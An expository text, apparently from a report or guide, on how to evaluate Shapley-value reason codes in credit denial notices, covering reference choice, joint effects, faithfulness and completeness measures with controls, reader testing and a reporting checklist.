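In a traditional scorecard, each factor adds a fixed number of points, so the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. If a model has interactions between factors, someone has to decide how to divide their joint effects. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, propose a four-step procedure for this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

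1. Group the features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
2. Choose a reference, which is an applicant profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the groups, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.
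4. Give the groups with the largest values as the reasons.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated credit-card data, using a neural network and denying credit to anyone whose probability of default is above 0.25. Their reference has the 75th-percentile value of each feature and a probability of default of 0.016. Their two denied applicants have probabilities of 0.294 and 0.858.

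| Group of features | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The main reasons for denying the first applicant are a short credit history and many inquiries, and for the second they are late payments and a short credit history. A notice shouldn't always list the same number of reasons. For example, only two groups raised the second applicant's score, so a third reason would be false.

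Without the grouping, three of the second applicant's four largest values would be for separate measures of late payments, and a four-reason notice would give almost the same reason three times. The evaluator also has to calculate the grouped values directly instead of adding up the separate ones. The separate values of the second applicant's two balance features add up to −0.173, but their value as a group is −0.328.

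### The selection rewritten as a correlation

Shanklin and colleagues asked which measure of faithfulness would rank notices in the same order as this procedure. The answer is a weighted version of faithfulness correlation. The evaluator fixes the number of reasons, resets every possible set of factors D to the reference's values (except the empty set and the full one), and computes

notice score = corr over D of [ s(x) − s(x with D reset) , share of the named factors that are in D ]

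weight of D ∝ 1 / [ C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|) ]

where m is the number of factors and C(m, |D|) is the number of sets of the same size as D. A notice scores well if the sets that lower the score most tend to contain the factors it names.

We can check this on the loan applicant with all four features, using an applicant with none of them as the reference. The notice "low income, missed payment" has a correlation of 0.918. Replacing the missed payment with either minor factor lowers the correlation to 0.628. It is 0.338 for a missed payment and one minor factor, and 0.048 for both minor factors. The average Shapley values of the factors in these notices are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each additional point of average Shapley value adds 0.29 to the correlation. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this relationship is always linear for notices of equal length.

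The reconstruction shows what the procedure assumes, but it can't test the procedure, because any notice that names the features with the largest Shapley values will get the highest possible score, however badly it serves the applicant. An evaluator needs a different measure to assess how well a notice serves the applicant.

### Choosing the reference

For credit denials, Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the boundary. A denial notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. A close reference also shows applicants where they fell short.

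Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration doesn't use one. Their first applicant's log-odds are 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cut-off, so about 93% of the difference that the Shapley values divide lies between barely qualifying and qualifying comfortably.

Even among applicants who narrowly qualified, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason for denial. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available credit. For the same model and applicant, the leading reason was the delinquency when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who narrowly qualified, but credit use when the group had more similar delinquency records and used 27% of their credit on average.

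The loan model shows how a single close reference can go wrong. The bank refuses anyone who scores 7 or more, and the applicant scores 10.

| Approved reference | Reference's score | Low income | Missed payment | Short history | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four features | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Low income and short history | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the five approved types that score 4 to 6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

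The second reference is the closest to the cut-off, but it shares the applicant's low income, so the explanation omits low income. Yet nobody without a low income can score more than 4, so low income contributes to every refusal. A notice that omitted it would be hard to reconcile with the rule against leaving out a principal reason. Averaging over several approved applicants near the cut-off keeps the comparison relevant and restores low income to the explanation. It is also closer to the CFPB's example, which uses averages.

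### Dividing joint effects

Shanklin and colleagues find no similar justification for how the procedure treats interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

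Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If a model imposes a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so none of it would be attributed to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a creditor who uses Shapley values has to justify how those values divide joint effects. They leave to future work what to compare in each test and whether to combine the results with a correlation.

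### Stating the claim and the reader

An evaluation plan should begin with the decision that the notice explains. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the CFPB requires reasons from the officer's review. Shapley values for the score wouldn't provide those reasons, because the refusal didn't come from the model. The same applies if the creditor automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, because the notice then has to give the bankruptcy as a reason.

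The plan should then state what the notice claims, for example that the named factors account for most of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. Otherwise, the bank can compare results from measures that test different claims and then choose the measure that favours its notices.

Evaluators can also confuse what affected the model's score with what predicts default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much a characteristic changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. If it raises the probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which is 0.81 in log-odds. They stress that this measure does not give a reason for refusal. High credit use may reveal little that the payment history doesn't already show, but if the model raised the score because of it, the notice has to reflect that.

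The reader here is the refused applicant, who may want to correct an error or improve a later application. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a different test, such as whether the notice ever cites an innocuous factor when a different factor decided the case.

### Measures, pass marks and controls

The plan should give one measure for each criterion, with a pass mark. For the loan notices, these could be:

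- Correlation: the share of named reasons that lower the score when the evaluator resets them to the reference's values. The pass mark is 100%, because the notice must be accurate.
- Completeness: the share of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's that disappears when the evaluator resets all the named factors together. The pass mark is 80% for every applicant.
- Complexity: the number of reasons. The limit is two, to suit a model with only four factors.

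The bank chose both the 80% figure and the limit of two reasons, since no rule sets either. The completeness measure doesn't use Shapley values, so it can reveal flaws in a notice selected using them. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the notice citing delinquency and inquiries accounts for 5.5 of the 9.5 points, or 58%. Delinquency and a short credit history would account for 74%.

The evaluator should put two controls through the same tests, a random notice and a deliberately wrong one. The table gives the results for the five types of applicant that the bank refuses, weighted equally. The reference is the applicant with none of the four features, which keeps the sums easy to check. (Ties are broken in the less favourable way.)

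| Two reasons chosen by | True reasons | Share of difference, average | Share of difference, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | 100% | 93% | 86% to 100% |
| Random draw | 75% | 55% | 0% to 100% |
| Smallest Shapley values | 50% | 16% | 0% to 30% |

The Shapley notices pass for all five types, and the controls show that this is not simply because the tests are easy. Without the controls, a reader might think 75% true reasons was a fairly good result, when a random draw achieves the same.

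With a pass mark of 90%, the notices for two of the five types would fail, at 86% and 88%. If the bank had looked at the results first, it could have set the mark at 85% and reported that every notice passed.

The bank should keep the three results separate. If it averaged them, a short notice that accounted for most of the score could pass even if it gave a false reason. The CFPB's interpretation does not excuse an inaccurate notice for being short.

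### Spread over applicants, runs and models

An average can hide the applicants for whom the notices fail. The evaluator should report the worst cases and the share of notices that fail to meet each target, with separate results for applicants near the cut-off and for those with little credit history. The choice of cases also affects what the tests can detect. For the loan applicant with all four features, every possible reason is true, so if the evaluation included only such applicants, even the deliberately wrong notices would be scored as fully accurate.

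The number of notices checked limits how low an error rate an evaluation can establish. If a random sample of 300 notices contains no false reasons, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then roughly 3 divided by the number of notices. A creditor that refuses 100,000 people a year could therefore be sending about 1,000 of them a false reason.

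Repeated runs are useful when the method uses random samples. With five groups and one reference, exact Shapley values take only 32 model evaluations, so a second run gives the same answer. If the creditor averages over a sample of approved applicants, the evaluator should draw new samples and count how often the named reasons change. When two reasons are nearly equal, which one is named may depend on the sample, and a single run would not reveal that.

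Retraining can also change the reasons, especially when features are collinear. If retraining produced the substitute formula that ignores missed payments, the second reason for the applicant with all four features would change from the missed payment to the recent move. Neither notice would be wrong, but the bank should report how often this happens, because applicants with identical records would get different reasons depending on when they applied.

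### Testing the notice with readers

A notice can pass all these tests and still be useless to the person who receives it. Liao and colleagues list comprehensibility and actionability (whether an explanation helps people decide what to do next) as criteria separate from faithfulness and compactness. They also cite evidence that a common test, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output, is a poor guide to success in real tasks.

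For a credit notice, a more realistic test would give participants a credit record with one wrong entry and ask what they would check or change. One group would see the bank's notice, and the other would see a notice with only general wording. The evaluator would record how many people found the error, how many pursued something irrelevant, and how long they took. Participants should resemble real applicants, since loan officers already know what the terms mean.

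Such a test could also compare wordings that the rules treat as equally acceptable. "Length of residence" is a permitted reason, but someone who has lived at the same address for twenty years might not know whether that was too long or too short. If many participants guess wrong, the bank should say which, even though the CFPB doesn't require it to.

### Software and the report

Open-source software can do much of the calculation. SHAP and Captum compute attributions, and Quantus computes measures of faithfulness and stability. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus as a reference implementation, but also warn that software may differ from the standard formulation of a method. Measures with the same name may also be on different scales, as with the rescaled entropy in *BEExAI*. A report should therefore give the software version and all settings, including defaults.

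Software can't decide whether an altered record makes sense. Credit utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so a program that resets one of these three columns at a time creates records that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat the three as a single block. Somebody also has to check that the phrase for each group of features accurately describes what the model scored, because standard measures score a list of numbers, while the applicant receives words.

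Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist from July 2026 covers most of the technical details. It has ten items:

1. The model and the output to explain
2. The features, their grouping and how the report displays them
3. The baseline or reference
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
5. The combinations of features or the path that the method evaluates
6. The mathematical properties that the method guarantees
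7. Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. The result of a test that randomises the model's weights or training labels
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. Known weaknesses that apply to the case

Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model that has 14 features, and report an infidelity of 0.012. Without a control, a reader can't tell whether this is good. They also give no measure of stability, although the ninth item on their list is to report one. They do disclose a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, so readers know that the method may understate the joint effect of these two features.

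The checklist omits complexity measures, pass marks, controls and results from readers, so a bank would have to add these. The bank should also publish the date it finalized the plan and any later changes. Otherwise an outside reader can't tell whether the bank chose its reference and pass marks before or after seeing which notices would pass.
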